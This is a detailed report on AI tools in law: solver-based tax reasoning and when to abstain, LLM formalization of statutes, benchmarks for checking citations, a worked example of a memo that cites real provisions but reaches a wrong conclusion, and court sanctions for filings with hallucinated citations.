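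In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) tested a harder version in which the model writes the relevant rules as well as the facts. If the program fails or takes longer than ten seconds, the tool gives no answer and refers the case to a tax professional. They also tried accepting an answer only when two separate attempts agreed.

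To compare these designs, they estimated what each would cost if its operator had to pay for its mistakes:

- An overstated tax costs the full amount of the overstatement.
- An understatement costs 20% of the shortfall, but only if the shortfall exceeds both $5,000 and 10% of the tax owed.
- A referral costs $270, the tax authority's estimate of what an average American spends on filing.
- Any other answer costs nothing.

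Alice owed $6,621. An answer of $7,181 would cost $560, the amount overpaid. An answer of $0 would cost 20% of the $6,621 shortfall, or $1,324. An answer of $2,000 would cost nothing, because the $4,621 shortfall is under $5,000. The estimate therefore assigns no cost to some serious errors.

The table shows GPT-5's results on SARA's 100 tax cases. The last column gives the average cost per case, with the margin of error at 90% confidence.

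| Method | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299 ± $288 |
| Two direct answers that agree | 73 | 9 | 18 | $219 ± $270 |
| Solver, rules written by the model | 53 | 13 | 34 | $123 ± $29 |
| Solver, rules written by people | 86 | 9 | 5 | $16 ± $10 |
| Refer every case | 0 | 0 | 100 | $270 |

By this estimate, answering directly costs slightly more than referring every client to a professional. Using the solver and deferring the cases where it fails saves $176 per case compared with direct answers, and $147 compared with referring everyone.

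The savings are uncertain because they depend on a few large errors. GPT-5's wrong answers cost about $1,250 each when it answered directly and about $240 each with the solver. Answers were only slightly more reliable with the solver, which was correct on 80% of the questions it answered, compared with 76% for direct answers.

Requiring two direct answers to agree produced 20 more correct answers and four fewer wrong ones than using the solver. It appears more expensive only because its nine errors were large, and the margin of error on its cost is wide enough to reverse the ranking. The best design also depends on the model. OpenAI's o3 got 75 cases right and 15 wrong with the solver, compared with 56 right and 44 wrong when it answered directly.

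With rules written by people and five similar solved cases as examples, the estimated cost fell to $15.78, not counting the cost of writing the rules. Jurayj and colleagues attribute this figure to two agreeing attempts in their text, but list it under a single attempt in their results table. The table must be right, because the two-attempt version declined ten cases, and those referrals alone would average $27 per case.

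The same reasoning gives a general rule for abstention. If an answer has probability q of being wrong and an error would cost L dollars, a $270 referral is worthwhile when:

q × L > $270

If an error would cost $1,250, a tool should defer when the chance of error is above about 22%. If an error would cost $27,000, it should defer above 1%. The chance of error is hard to estimate. A program that fails to run is only a rough warning sign, and all 13 of GPT-5's wrong answers with the solver came from programs that ran normally.

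### Having models write the rules

A solver would be much cheaper to build if models could reliably translate statutes into code. *Closing the Loop* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4.1 translated French tax law into Catala, a programming language that expresses statutes as general rules with exceptions. The code was syntactically valid 88.8% of the time, but valid code can still state the wrong rule.

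In *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency*, Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz (2025) studied § 121 of the Internal Revenue Code, which exempts profit from selling a home up to $250,000 for one person or $500,000 for a qualifying couple. People who move early for certain reasons get a reduced limit. The statute applies the reduction to the individual or joint limit, "whichever is applicable", but does not specify which applies when only one spouse qualifies in full.

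Suppose a husband meets the two-year requirement and his wife has lived in the house for only 12 months when her job forces them to move. The two readings give different limits:

Separate limits: $250,000 + (12/24 × $250,000) = $375,000

Joint limit: 12/24 × $500,000 = $250,000

GPT-4o translated the section into Prolog, and the researchers worked with it until the code ran. The working program still had four substantive errors:

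- It included only one of the two readings.
- It left out the rule that the reduction depends on the shortest of three periods: ownership, use and time since the last exemption.
- It reduced the limit even for people who qualified in full.
- It let one spouse's history satisfy conditions that apply to each spouse separately.

GPT-5 identified these errors by comparing the program with an expert's formalization of the same section. The corrected version showed that the readings give different results whenever one spouse's qualifying period is under 24 months. This kind of check is useful for testing draft legislation, but the researchers already knew about the inconsistency and had an expert's version to work from. An IRS regulation had also settled the question in favor of the separate limits.

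Tax forms are easier than statutes to translate into programs because the IRS has already interpreted the law and divided the calculation into lines. Han and colleagues had models turn forms and their instructions into Lean programs, with one function for each calculated line. The programs were run automatically on completed returns, and the model rewrote any function that gave a wrong value. GPT-6's final program got every return right in a separate test, while GPT-6 got 66% right when it answered directly with web search. Judging from the percentages, the programs were tested on 40 returns and the direct answers on 50, so the comparison is not exact.

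GPT-6's first draft already scored 95%, so most of its gain came from writing a program, not from repairing it. Repair mattered more for GPT-5.5, which rose from 17.5% to 95%. But GPT-5.5 scored only 35% on the previous year's forms, because a mistake in one line affected every return due a refund.

Passing such a test does not prove that a program is correct. The test returns covered only about 73% of the program's branches, the alternative paths for taxpayers in different circumstances. The researchers also compared 50 of Claude Opus 5.5's functions with reference versions. They proved 43 equivalent, and for the other seven they found inputs on which the two versions gave different results. Opus was wrong in six of these cases and the reference version in one.

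### Words that resist formalization

Some disagreements between formalizations reflect real uncertainty in the law. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026) had nine models turn ten provisions of EU law into trees of conditions, then used a solver to find cases on which two trees gave different results. About half of the 304 pairs with enough in common to compare differed on at least one case.

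One case involved software, sold to the police, that sorts people by race from their facial features. Four models' versions of Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibited it and four allowed it. The versions differed on whether an exception for law enforcement covers only lawfully acquired data, which legal commentators also dispute. Other disagreements came from plain mistakes, and the method cannot reveal an error that both versions share. The models also had only the text of each article, without the definitions and guidance a lawyer would consult.

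Formalization is hardest with open-textured words, where the drafters have not settled in advance how the word applies to new facts. Suppose a lease requires "reasonable" notice. A programmer can replace "reasonable" with 30 days, but that changes the rule. Alternatively, the program can ask someone to decide whether the notice was reasonable, but then the solver does not resolve the disputed question. In the Tort Claims Act, a formal rule can easily capture whether an officer has the power to make arrests, but deciding whether he acted "within the scope of his office or employment" can require judgment.

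SARA is a weak test of this problem because its creators edited the statute to remove ambiguity. The problem arises often in ordinary contract language. One clause that Wang and colleagues examined covers information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed". Most lawyers would probably include spoken information, but a solver cannot do so unless someone adds the assumption that speech is a form of disclosure. Two human annotators applying strict logical definitions disagreed on 19% of the examples, mostly over whether a conclusion needed such an extra assumption.

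A solver can still help by isolating the judgment. The tool could run the lease program twice, once treating the notice as reasonable and once as unreasonable. If the result is the same, nobody needs to decide whether the notice was reasonable. If it differs, the tool can abstain and put that question to the lawyer. Wang and colleagues propose a more general version, in which the solver finds the smallest set of assumptions that would change its answer, but they have not yet tested it with lawyers.

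## Checking an answer before relying on it

Even a well-designed tool will give some wrong answers, and courts hold the lawyer responsible for checking the answers. The person checking usually sees only the finished answer. It makes sense to start with the quickest checks and end with the slowest, because an answer that cites a nonexistent case needs no further reading. An answer that passes all the quick checks can still be wrong.

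### A memo with real citations and a wrong conclusion

Debt buyers are companies that buy unpaid consumer debts and try to collect them. If a borrower doesn't respond to a debt buyer's lawsuit, the company can ask for a default judgment, which a court enters without a trial. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) lists what the Los Angeles Superior Court must verify before entering one, mostly under §§ 1788.58 to 1788.60 of the California Civil Code.

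Suppose a bank writes off a credit card debt and sells it to Alder. Alder sells it to Birch, and Birch sells it to Calder, which sues the borrower. The complaint makes every allegation the statute requires. Calder's sworn declaration includes records of the first and third sales but nothing about the second. In September 2025 Calder asks for a default judgment, and a tool writes this invented memo:

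> The court can enter default judgment. The complaint alleges the balance when the bank wrote off the debt (§ 1788.58(a)(4)), the date of last payment (§ 1788.58(a)(5)), the borrower's last known address (§ 1788.58(a)(7)) and every later buyer of the debt (§ 1788.58(a)(8)). It also includes a monthly statement showing a purchase (§ 1788.60(b)).

All five citations are real, and each provision supports the statement that cites it, but the conclusion is wrong. Section 1788.60(a), which the memo omits, requires evidence of the chain of ownership in a sworn declaration. Calder has no evidence that Alder sold the debt to Birch. Worledge and colleagues classify this gap as a major defect that rules out default judgment.

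| Check | What it catches | What it misses | The memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The authority exists | Fabricated authorities | Real authorities that say something else | Passes |
| 2. Quotations and page or paragraph numbers are right | Altered wording, references to the wrong passage | Accurate quotations taken out of context | Passes |
| 3. The provision was in force on the relevant date | Repealed or amended provisions, overruled cases | Current law that does not govern the question | Passes |
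| 4. The source supports the proposition | Misgrounded answers | Provisions the answer leaves out | Passes |
| 5. The answer followed every definition, exception and cross-reference | Missing conditions and exceptions | Correct rules applied badly to the facts | Fails, because it omits § 1788.60(a) |
| 6. The conclusion follows for these facts | Wrong dates and amounts, missing proof | Facts the client left out or got wrong | Fails, because nothing proves the second sale |

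An answer can also fail only the sixth check. Suppose Calder proves every sale, but the borrower last paid on March 3, 2021, and Calder filed the complaint on May 12, 2025. A memo could state the four-year time limit correctly and still call the claim timely, although Calder filed it more than two months late.

The tool's own confidence is a poor substitute for the third check. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three chatbots on 60 cases about Indian contract law, where an amendment had made courts less free to refuse to enforce a contract. Meta AI gave confident wrong answers in 31.7% of cases, Perplexity in 15.0% and ChatGPT in 6.7%. Meta AI's wrong answers often applied the old rule, and it rated its confidence at 9.1 out of 10 on average.

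The first two checks also have to cover the final text, because a model can corrupt a citation that a lawyer has already verified. *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (Dahl and Martínez, 2026) describes a lawyer at Latham & Watkins who gave a chatbot the correct title, year and link for a source and asked it to format the citation. The chatbot returned the wrong title and authors, and she filed them with the court.

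### How well software finds bad citations

Software can run some of these checks on a whole document. Berman (2026), in *Cite Checking to Find Hallucinated Cases Deemed Insufficient*, quotes a federal appeals court's reminder that lawyers can submit entire briefs to Westlaw or LexisNexis to check citations. ABA Journal describes a smaller product, CiteSentinel, that checks only whether the cited cases are valid and starts at $19.99 per document.

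The Princeton study by Liu and colleagues, which also measured how often ChatGPT models invent cases, includes a benchmark for citation checkers. It sorts bad case citations into five types, drawn from real court filings:

- **Nonexistent citation:** one litigant cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which is not a real case.
- **Wrong case name:** a lawyer cited a Pennsylvania case under a Westlaw number that belongs to a New York one.
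- **Wrong page reference:** the case is right, but the cited page does not contain the quotation or support the statement.
- **Misquotation:** the quoted words do not appear in the case.
- **Misrepresented content:** a lawyer cited a defamation case for a rule about proving the exact words used, which the case does not discuss.

Liu and colleagues took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeals briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before chatbots were in common use, and put errors into half of them. They then checked 300 statements of case holdings on Westlaw and added them to the set. Language models had written these statements for the earlier study by Dahl and colleagues. The full set has 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 contain an error.

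They tested five models as agents that could search the web and the free case database CourtListener, with up to 30 steps per excerpt. They also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, running Claude Opus 4.8. The table shows the share of errors in 390 test excerpts that four of the six systems found.

| Type of error | GPT-5 | Claude Code | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
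| Nonexistent citation | 100% | 93.5% | 100% | 58.1% |
| Wrong case name | 100% | 83.8% | 100% | 49.1% |
| Wrong page reference | 52.8% | 3.6% | 18.9% | 18.9% |
| Misquotation | 95.2% | 71.7% | 78.6% | 31.0% |
| Misrepresented content | 83.2% | 66.4% | 60.3% | 45.8% |
| All errors | 84.4% | 62.8% | 66.9% | 41.1% |
| **Share of flags that were correct** | 40.8% | 76.1% | 16.9% | 12.0% |

GPT-5 found every nonexistent citation and wrong name, but it missed about one in six misrepresentations and nearly half of the wrong page references. Liu and colleagues also list misquotations among its weak points, although it found 95.2% of them. Without search tools, GPT-5 found only 58.2% of all errors.

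The perfect scores on nonexistent citations probably overstate how well the software would do on real filings. Liu and colleagues created these errors by citing law reports that do not exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th". Chatbots usually attribute invented cases to real law reports, and those citations are harder to spot. The Claude Code column is not quite comparable with the others, because its percentages are consistent with a version of the test that had 331 errors, while the others are consistent with one that had 314.

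Page references are hard to check partly because free databases often lack page numbers. About a fifth of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. In the earlier version of Liu and colleagues' study, from May 2026, GPT-5 found only 18.2% of the errors in page references, so its score on them is sensitive to the details of the test.

False alarms were a bigger problem for GPT-5 than missed errors. It raised about one false alarm per excerpt, while Claude Code raised about one for every six excerpts. The problem looks worse in a realistic brief, where far fewer citations are wrong. Suppose a brief has 100 citations, two of them wrong. If false alarms occur at the same rate per correct citation as in the test, GPT-5 would probably find both errors but raise roughly 36 false alarms. Claude Code would raise about six but have a fair chance of missing one of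 the errors.

Some false alarms come from gaps in the CourtListener database. About 10% of the citations in the original briefs were missing from it, mostly because they used Westlaw or Lexis numbers. Of the 132 correct citations in the test that could not be found in CourtListener, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% as errors, GPT-5 25.0% and Claude Code 10.9%. A person who can't find a case in a free database should not take that as proof that the case is fake.

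The agents also found 17 mistakes that human lawyers had made in the original briefs, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*. Newer models have since replaced all the ones tested and may do better. But the benchmark covers only case citations, and none of its five error types is an overruled case or a missing exception.

### Checking whether the source supports the claim

*When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tests the fourth check alone. Its benchmark, PARCEL, gives a model the full text of a court decision and one claim about it. The model has to classify the claim as supported by the decision, contradicted by it or not addressed in it.

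The claims imitate the short notes that lawyers put in parentheses after a citation, such as "(holding that the crime of making a terroristic threat is a bail-qualifying offense)". Demir and Canbaz collected examples from briefs to New York's highest court. A language model then wrote 849 supported claims about 85 of the court's decisions from 2024 and 2025, and altered them to produce false ones, bringing the set to 3,396 claims. Some alterations reversed the outcome or credited the majority's holding to a dissent. Others added a precedent or procedural detail that is not in the decision.

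| Model | Accuracy | Contradicted claims accepted as supported | Unaddressed claims accepted as supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 95% | 2.4% | 8.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 94% | 1.2% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 93% | 3.0% | 12.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90% | 6.7% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 9.1% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 4.4% | 48.8% |

Every model was worse at detecting missing support than at detecting contradictions. The models did worst on claims that added a precedent the decision had not cited, classifying 72% of them correctly on average. A model can find a contradiction in a particular passage, but it has to check the whole opinion to conclude that the opinion does not address a point.

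Some of the accepted claims were arguably fine. One described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision cites that offense only by section number, so Demir and Canbaz count the claim as unsupported, though they agree it describes the statute accurately. Many lawyers would also accept the claim. Gemini 3 Flash's lead also warrants some caution, because the same model extracted the examples from the briefs and apparently wrote the test claims.

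These scores are higher than those for misrepresented content in the Princeton benchmark, but PARCEL's task is easier. It gives the model the right document and a single claim, whereas the Princeton agents had to find the citations in an excerpt, retrieve each opinion and then compare them.

### Why reasoning errors need a fresh reading of the statute

Software is best at finding the errors that a person can also find quickly. Checking whether a case exists or has the right name means comparing a short piece of text with a database record. Both software and people take longer to tell whether an answer misrepresents a case, because they have to read the opinion and interpret it.

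A missing exception is even harder to detect, because there may be no sign of it in the answer or the source it cites. A perfect checker that compared each sentence of the Calder memo with its citation would approve all of them. The memo's conclusion is defeated by § 1788.60(a), which the memo doesn't cite, so a checker that looks up only the cited provisions would miss it.

The fifth check therefore has to start from the statute. The reader lists the conditions for the result, looks up each defined term, follows references to other provisions, and looks for provisions that refer back to the one cited. Section 1788.58 sets out what the complaint must allege, and § 1788.60(a) adds that the company must prove it. A reader who stopped after § 1788.58 would make the same mistake as the memo. Making the list before rereading the answer keeps the answer's outline from determining what the reader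 looks for.

Software can help with this check once people have made the list. Worledge and colleagues worked with judges and court lawyers to break the California rules into seven requirements. Their Default Assistant uses language models to compare a case file with each requirement and shows the passage it relied on. In a controlled study of 66 law students, those using the assistant were on average 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster per requirement. On requirements that needed a long search through the documents, the assistant cut errors by up to 62%.

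A tool like this could catch Calder's missing sale because experts had already listed proof of ownership as a requirement. The study doesn't show that a model could have made the list itself. Preparing a list takes considerable work, so it makes most sense for questions that recur often, such as those in debt cases, where the Los Angeles court receives up to 30,000 default judgment requests a year.

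### How often people check

Few studies directly measure how much practicing lawyers over-rely on AI. Liu and colleagues count more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, but nobody knows how many filings used AI without a problem. According to Legaltech Hub's *AI Writes the Brief, AI Checks the Brief. What Could Go Wrong?*, the failure rate of verification can hardly be measured either, because the errors it misses usually stay hidden unless another person notices them.

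Evidence from other groups is mostly self-reported. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, law students who had come across fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had never come across one. Finding fabrications may teach people to check, but people who check more also find more fabrications. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined Reddit users' accounts of AI legal advice and found that most did not mention verifying the advice before acting on it, though some may have done so.

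A tool's design can affect how carefully people check its answers. Worledge and colleagues cite research in which explanations made users more likely to accept a wrong recommendation. Explanations that let users compare the recommendation with the evidence can reduce this effect, which is why the Default Assistant highlights passages in the original documents.

People checking cases under time pressure also miss errors when no AI is involved. Worledge and colleagues reviewed 188 cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted default judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount. The court's lawyers spend an estimated four minutes on each case, based on their hours and caseload.

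### What checking costs

Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that the time AI saves creates a matching need to verify its output, so its net value to lawyers is often negligible. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a practitioner's reply, objects that Yuvaraj has no timing data and that lawyers have to verify all work anyway, including memos by junior colleagues. Above the Law (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which AI cuts research from six hours to 30 minutes but checking takes ten hours.

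A simple formula shows what the disagreement depends on:

net saving = D − (n × c) − s

D is the drafting time saved, n is the number of citations, c is the time to check each one, and s is the time to reread the statute and apply it to the facts. Suppose a memo with 12 citations takes 180 minutes to research and write by hand, or 40 minutes with AI, so D is 140 minutes. The checking times in the table are also assumptions.

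| Checks done | Checking time | Net saving |
|---|---|---|
| Existence only, at 1 minute per citation | 12 minutes | 128 minutes |
| Also quotations, page references and dates, at 3 minutes per citation in total | 36 minutes | 104 minutes |
| Also whether each source supports its claim, at 10 minutes per citation in total | 120 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Also rereading the statute and applying it, at 45 minutes | 165 minutes | −25 minutes |

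With all six checks, the AI memo stops saving time at 9.5 citations, since (140 − 45) / 10 = 9.5. But a memo written by hand also needs a final check, which is Slaw's objection. If that check takes 30 minutes, the AI memo is five minutes faster instead of 25 minutes slower. Small changes in the assumptions can therefore reverse the result.

Questions about a single statute often take less time to check. The Calder memo's five citations all come from two nearby sections, so one careful reading covers the last three checks. If that reading takes 45 minutes and the quick checks take another five, checking reduces the time saved from 140 minutes to 90.

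Software would save only part of the checking time. At the false alarm rates estimated above, a 12-citation memo would produce about four false alarms with GPT-5 and fewer than one with Claude Code. If each takes five minutes to resolve, they would take about 22 minutes with GPT-5 and four with Claude Code, compared with 36 minutes for doing the quick checks by hand.

The available time measurements come from related tasks. Trained law students took an average of 14.1 minutes to check one of the California case files, which are about 55 pages long, but they had written guidelines and did not have to find the law. In the *AI-Powered Lawyering* trial, the two AI tools raised productivity by 34% to 140% on five of six tasks. If productivity means output per hour, the same work would take 25% to 58% less time, saving 46 to 105 minutes on a 180-minute memo. Those gains presumably already account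 for the time students spent checking, and some hallucinations still reached the finished work.

Time saved is also the wrong measure when a mistake would be expensive. At $300 an hour for a lawyer's time, the 45-minute reading costs $225. If the reading prevents an error that would otherwise occur 5% of the time, it is worth the expense whenever that error would cost more than $4,500.

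## What courts and professional rules require of the lawyer

A US lawyer who files a document containing an AI tool's mistake is responsible for that mistake under rules that mostly predate the tools. Those rules cover errors of legal reasoning as well as invented cases, but the published sanctions decisions are mainly about fabrication.

### Duties that apply to any tool

The American Bar Association (ABA) writes model rules of professional conduct that nearly every state has adopted in some form. Its Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies them to generative AI. Together with Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, they impose the duties that matter most here:

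- **Competence** (Model Rule 1.1): A lawyer needs the knowledge, thoroughness and preparation that the matter requires, and has to keep up with relevant technology.
- **Candor** (Model Rule 3.3): A lawyer may not knowingly misstate the law to a court and has to correct an earlier misstatement. The lawyer must also disclose controlling authority against the client if the opponent has not.
- **Supervision** (Model Rules 5.1 and 5.3): A lawyer has to make reasonable efforts to oversee junior lawyers, assistants and outside services.
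- **Certification** (Rule 11): By signing a filing in a federal civil case, a lawyer certifies that a reasonable inquiry supports its claims about the law and the facts. The rule also binds people who represent themselves, as Mississippi Free Press' *AI Hallucinations Prompt Mississippi Judge to Boot All Lawyers From Case* (2026) notes.

Opinion 512 tells lawyers to review AI output before filing it and to correct misstatements of law, missing controlling authority and misleading arguments. The duty therefore extends to an argument like the Calder memo, which cited only real sources but left out the provision that defeated its conclusion. How much checking is needed depends on the tool and the task.

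An error is not automatically a breach, though, because Rule 11 requires a reasonable inquiry rather than a correct answer. A lawyer who studied a statute and misunderstood an exception may have complied, and federal appeals courts themselves misread the Tort Claims Act for decades. But an invented case in a brief is strong evidence that nobody checked, because almost any inquiry would have exposed it.

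Bar associations and courts have mostly restated these duties for AI instead of adding new ones. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* takes this position explicitly. The opinion covers AI agents as well as other generative tools, according to National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026). The New York State Bar Association's *AI and the Courts* describes Part 161, New York's court rule on AI, as largely reflecting existing obligations.

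Some newer rules are more specific. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a change to one state's court rules that requires filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". A lawyer could comply with it and still overlook an exception, so the general duties still matter.

The Virginia State Bar's *VSB Seeks Comment on Proposed Legal Ethics Opinion 1902* (2026) describes a draft opinion on whether the duties of competence and diligence require a lawyer to identify misstatements in an opponent's filing and tell the court. The draft also discusses when a lawyer must report opposing counsel for discipline.

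English lawyers who use AI for research have a similar professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. The High Court held this in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), where it considered two cases in which lawyers had relied on nonexistent authorities. It also called on managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers to take practical steps to ensure that lawyers do so. Possible penalties range from public criticism and costs orders to contempt proceedings.

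The Bureau of Investigative Journalism has since found at least 25 cases in 2026 affected by undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister relied on an invented ruling attributed to a senior judge. A senior crown prosecutor also cited an imaginary case, and two High Court judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory", according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026).

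### Sanctions from *Mata* to 2026

The first widely known case was *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline. The plaintiff's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the plaintiff's lawyers stood by them and filed supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated. These details come from Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions.

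In June 2023 the judge found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty. He wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (Hicks 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). "Existing law" is Rule 11's term for what must support a legal claim.

Decisions from 2026 cover a wider range of errors and penalties.

| Decision | What the filings got wrong | Main consequences |
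|---|---|---|
| *United States v. Farris*, Sixth Circuit | False quotations and misstated holdings, all from real authorities | Loss of the fee, removal from the case, referral for possible discipline |
| *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, federal court in Mississippi | Nonexistent authorities, cited by both sides | Removal of all four lawyers, fines of $1,000 to $3,500, a two-year bar for two of them |
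| *Lnu v. Blanche*, Ninth Circuit | Nonexistent cases and false quotations | Six-month suspension and $2,500 fine for each of two lawyers |
| A murder appeal, New Mexico Supreme Court | Testimony from invented witnesses | $5,000 fine, contempt, referral for discipline |
| *Leiske v. Kidd*, Delaware Court of Chancery | False quotations and wrong descriptions of real cases | $2,500 payment |

*Farris* is the most relevant case for people who use commercial legal tools. A court-appointed lawyer was challenging an increase in his client's sentence for playing a leading role in drug trafficking. A staff member uploaded documents to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI tool, to produce a first draft, which the lawyer then worked on for six hours.

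The Sixth Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Farris* (2026) lists three quotations in the brief that do not appear in the sources cited for them. One was attributed to the official commentary on the federal Sentencing Guidelines. The brief also said that the court had reversed a similar increase in an earlier case, *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld it.

The Sixth Circuit held that citing real authorities did not excuse the lawyer, and that leaving staff to supervise the AI's work did not meet his obligations. Citing the study by Magesh and colleagues, the court warned that the risks remain "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". The opinion does not identify the passages that CoCounsel retrieved, so a reader cannot tell whether retrieval or reasoning caused the errors.

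In *Withers*, a dispute over a lawyer's fees, both sides' briefs cited authorities that the court could not find. The two out-of-state lawyers who wrote the briefs had used AI without verifying the results. One had used software she knew was not designed to produce Mississippi case law, and had ignored her firm's policy on checking AI output, as Mississippi Free Press reports.

Each side also had a local lawyer who failed to review the briefs. ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors* quotes the judge's warning about "serving as a rubberstamp when acting as local counsel". She fined the two local lawyers $1,000 each.

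A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over false authorities in a brief, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The judge did not fine the third, a local lawyer, because he had received the brief at the last minute. The local lawyer took responsibility for its errors anyway.

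The New Mexico case involved false facts rather than false law. The lawyer gave ChatGPT a computer-generated trial transcript and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary". His brief for a man sentenced to life in prison then described testimony from people who did not exist, as The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports. To catch this, someone had to compare the brief with the trial record, because looking up every legal citation would not have revealed it.

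The lawyer in *Leiske* chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. Brinsa reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that after opponents pointed out false quotations in a brief, the lawyer filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The judge spared the firm, which required an experienced lawyer to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees.

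An Oregon federal court had already rejected a similar correction in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. According to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, the lawyers had deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law those cases were supposed to support, and the court called this a coverup. The lawyers in *Leiske* also removed what a quick search could expose and kept the unsupported claims about the law.

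In *After the Hallucination*, Feldman (2026) reviewed 100 recent cases and found that the seriousness of the error sets a baseline for the penalty, but the lawyer's response, including candor, delay, concealment and blame shifting, often determines how severe the consequences become. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that in *Lnu*, the Ninth Circuit rejected a defense that the errors were mere typos.

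Judges also differ on whether erroneous citations warrant sanctions. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a Seventh Circuit case in which a dissenting judge wanted sanctions for "an astonishing number of erroneous and even hallucinated citations". The majority only reminded the lawyer to exercise care and diligence.

### What the Charlotin database counts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains the most widely cited list of these decisions. It had 2,184 cases on October 10, 2026, and 2,334 by late November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

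To qualify for Charlotin's list, a decision must discuss the use of AI more than in passing, and the court must find or imply that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, though Charlotin makes an exception for some decisions involving alleged but unconfirmed AI use. The list includes warnings as well as sanctions and does not attempt to cover every fake citation.

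Most entries involve people representing themselves. Vaquill downloaded the data in October and counted 1,492 US entries, of which 885 (59%) involved self-represented people and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyer entries were marked as leading to a professional sanction. A separate UK collection, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), classifies 64% of its 100 entries as involving people without lawyers, 18% as involving lawyers, and the rest as mixed or unclear. It also includes suspected and disputed cases.

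These shares do not show that lawyers make fewer mistakes, because nobody knows how many filings each group prepared with AI. Lee gives the same warning about his own figures.

The database can't be used to rank tools either. Courts identified the tool in only 117 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers. About 57 of those mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers. ChatGPT may appear most often just because more people use it.

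Trends are also hard to interpret. US entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. More lawyers may have made mistakes, but courts may also have become better at noticing them and Charlotin better at finding the decisions.

The worldwide number of cases has fallen more recently. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 a little over halfway through the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools.

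Some of the decline may disappear as he adds older cases. The database grew by 150 entries between October 10 and the November count, but had only 117 entries from the fourth quarter. If the November figures are from the same date, at least 33 of the new entries must be from earlier quarters.

Charlotin concludes that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) described an earlier count of 719 as potentially a tiny share of US litigation, but warned that the danger of hallucinated law lies in the cases that go undetected. The low count is more reassuring about invented cases that courts discuss than about mistakes that nobody notices.

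### Why sanctions largely miss reasoning errors

An opponent who searches for an invented case and finds nothing has good reason to suspect AI. A misapplied exception, even if the opponent notices it, looks like a mistake lawyers also made before chatbots existed. The judge will probably reject the argument without asking how the lawyer wrote it. Unless the decision discusses AI, it does not meet the database's main rule for inclusion.

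Courts do record misstatements of real authorities, but often alongside something easier to spot. In *Farris*, the first clue was the brief's file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results". The judges then found the false quotations and misstated holdings. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, another Sixth Circuit case from 2026, the briefs contained more than 24 fake citations, as well as real ones that did not support the argument, according to Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations*.

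LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) reports that the briefs in *Whiting* repeatedly quoted a decision as saying that losing a case does not make it frivolous. The decision contains no such sentence and concerns which local market should determine a lawyer's hourly fees. A text search would have exposed the false quotation, but if the briefs had paraphrased instead, someone would have had to read the decision to find the error.

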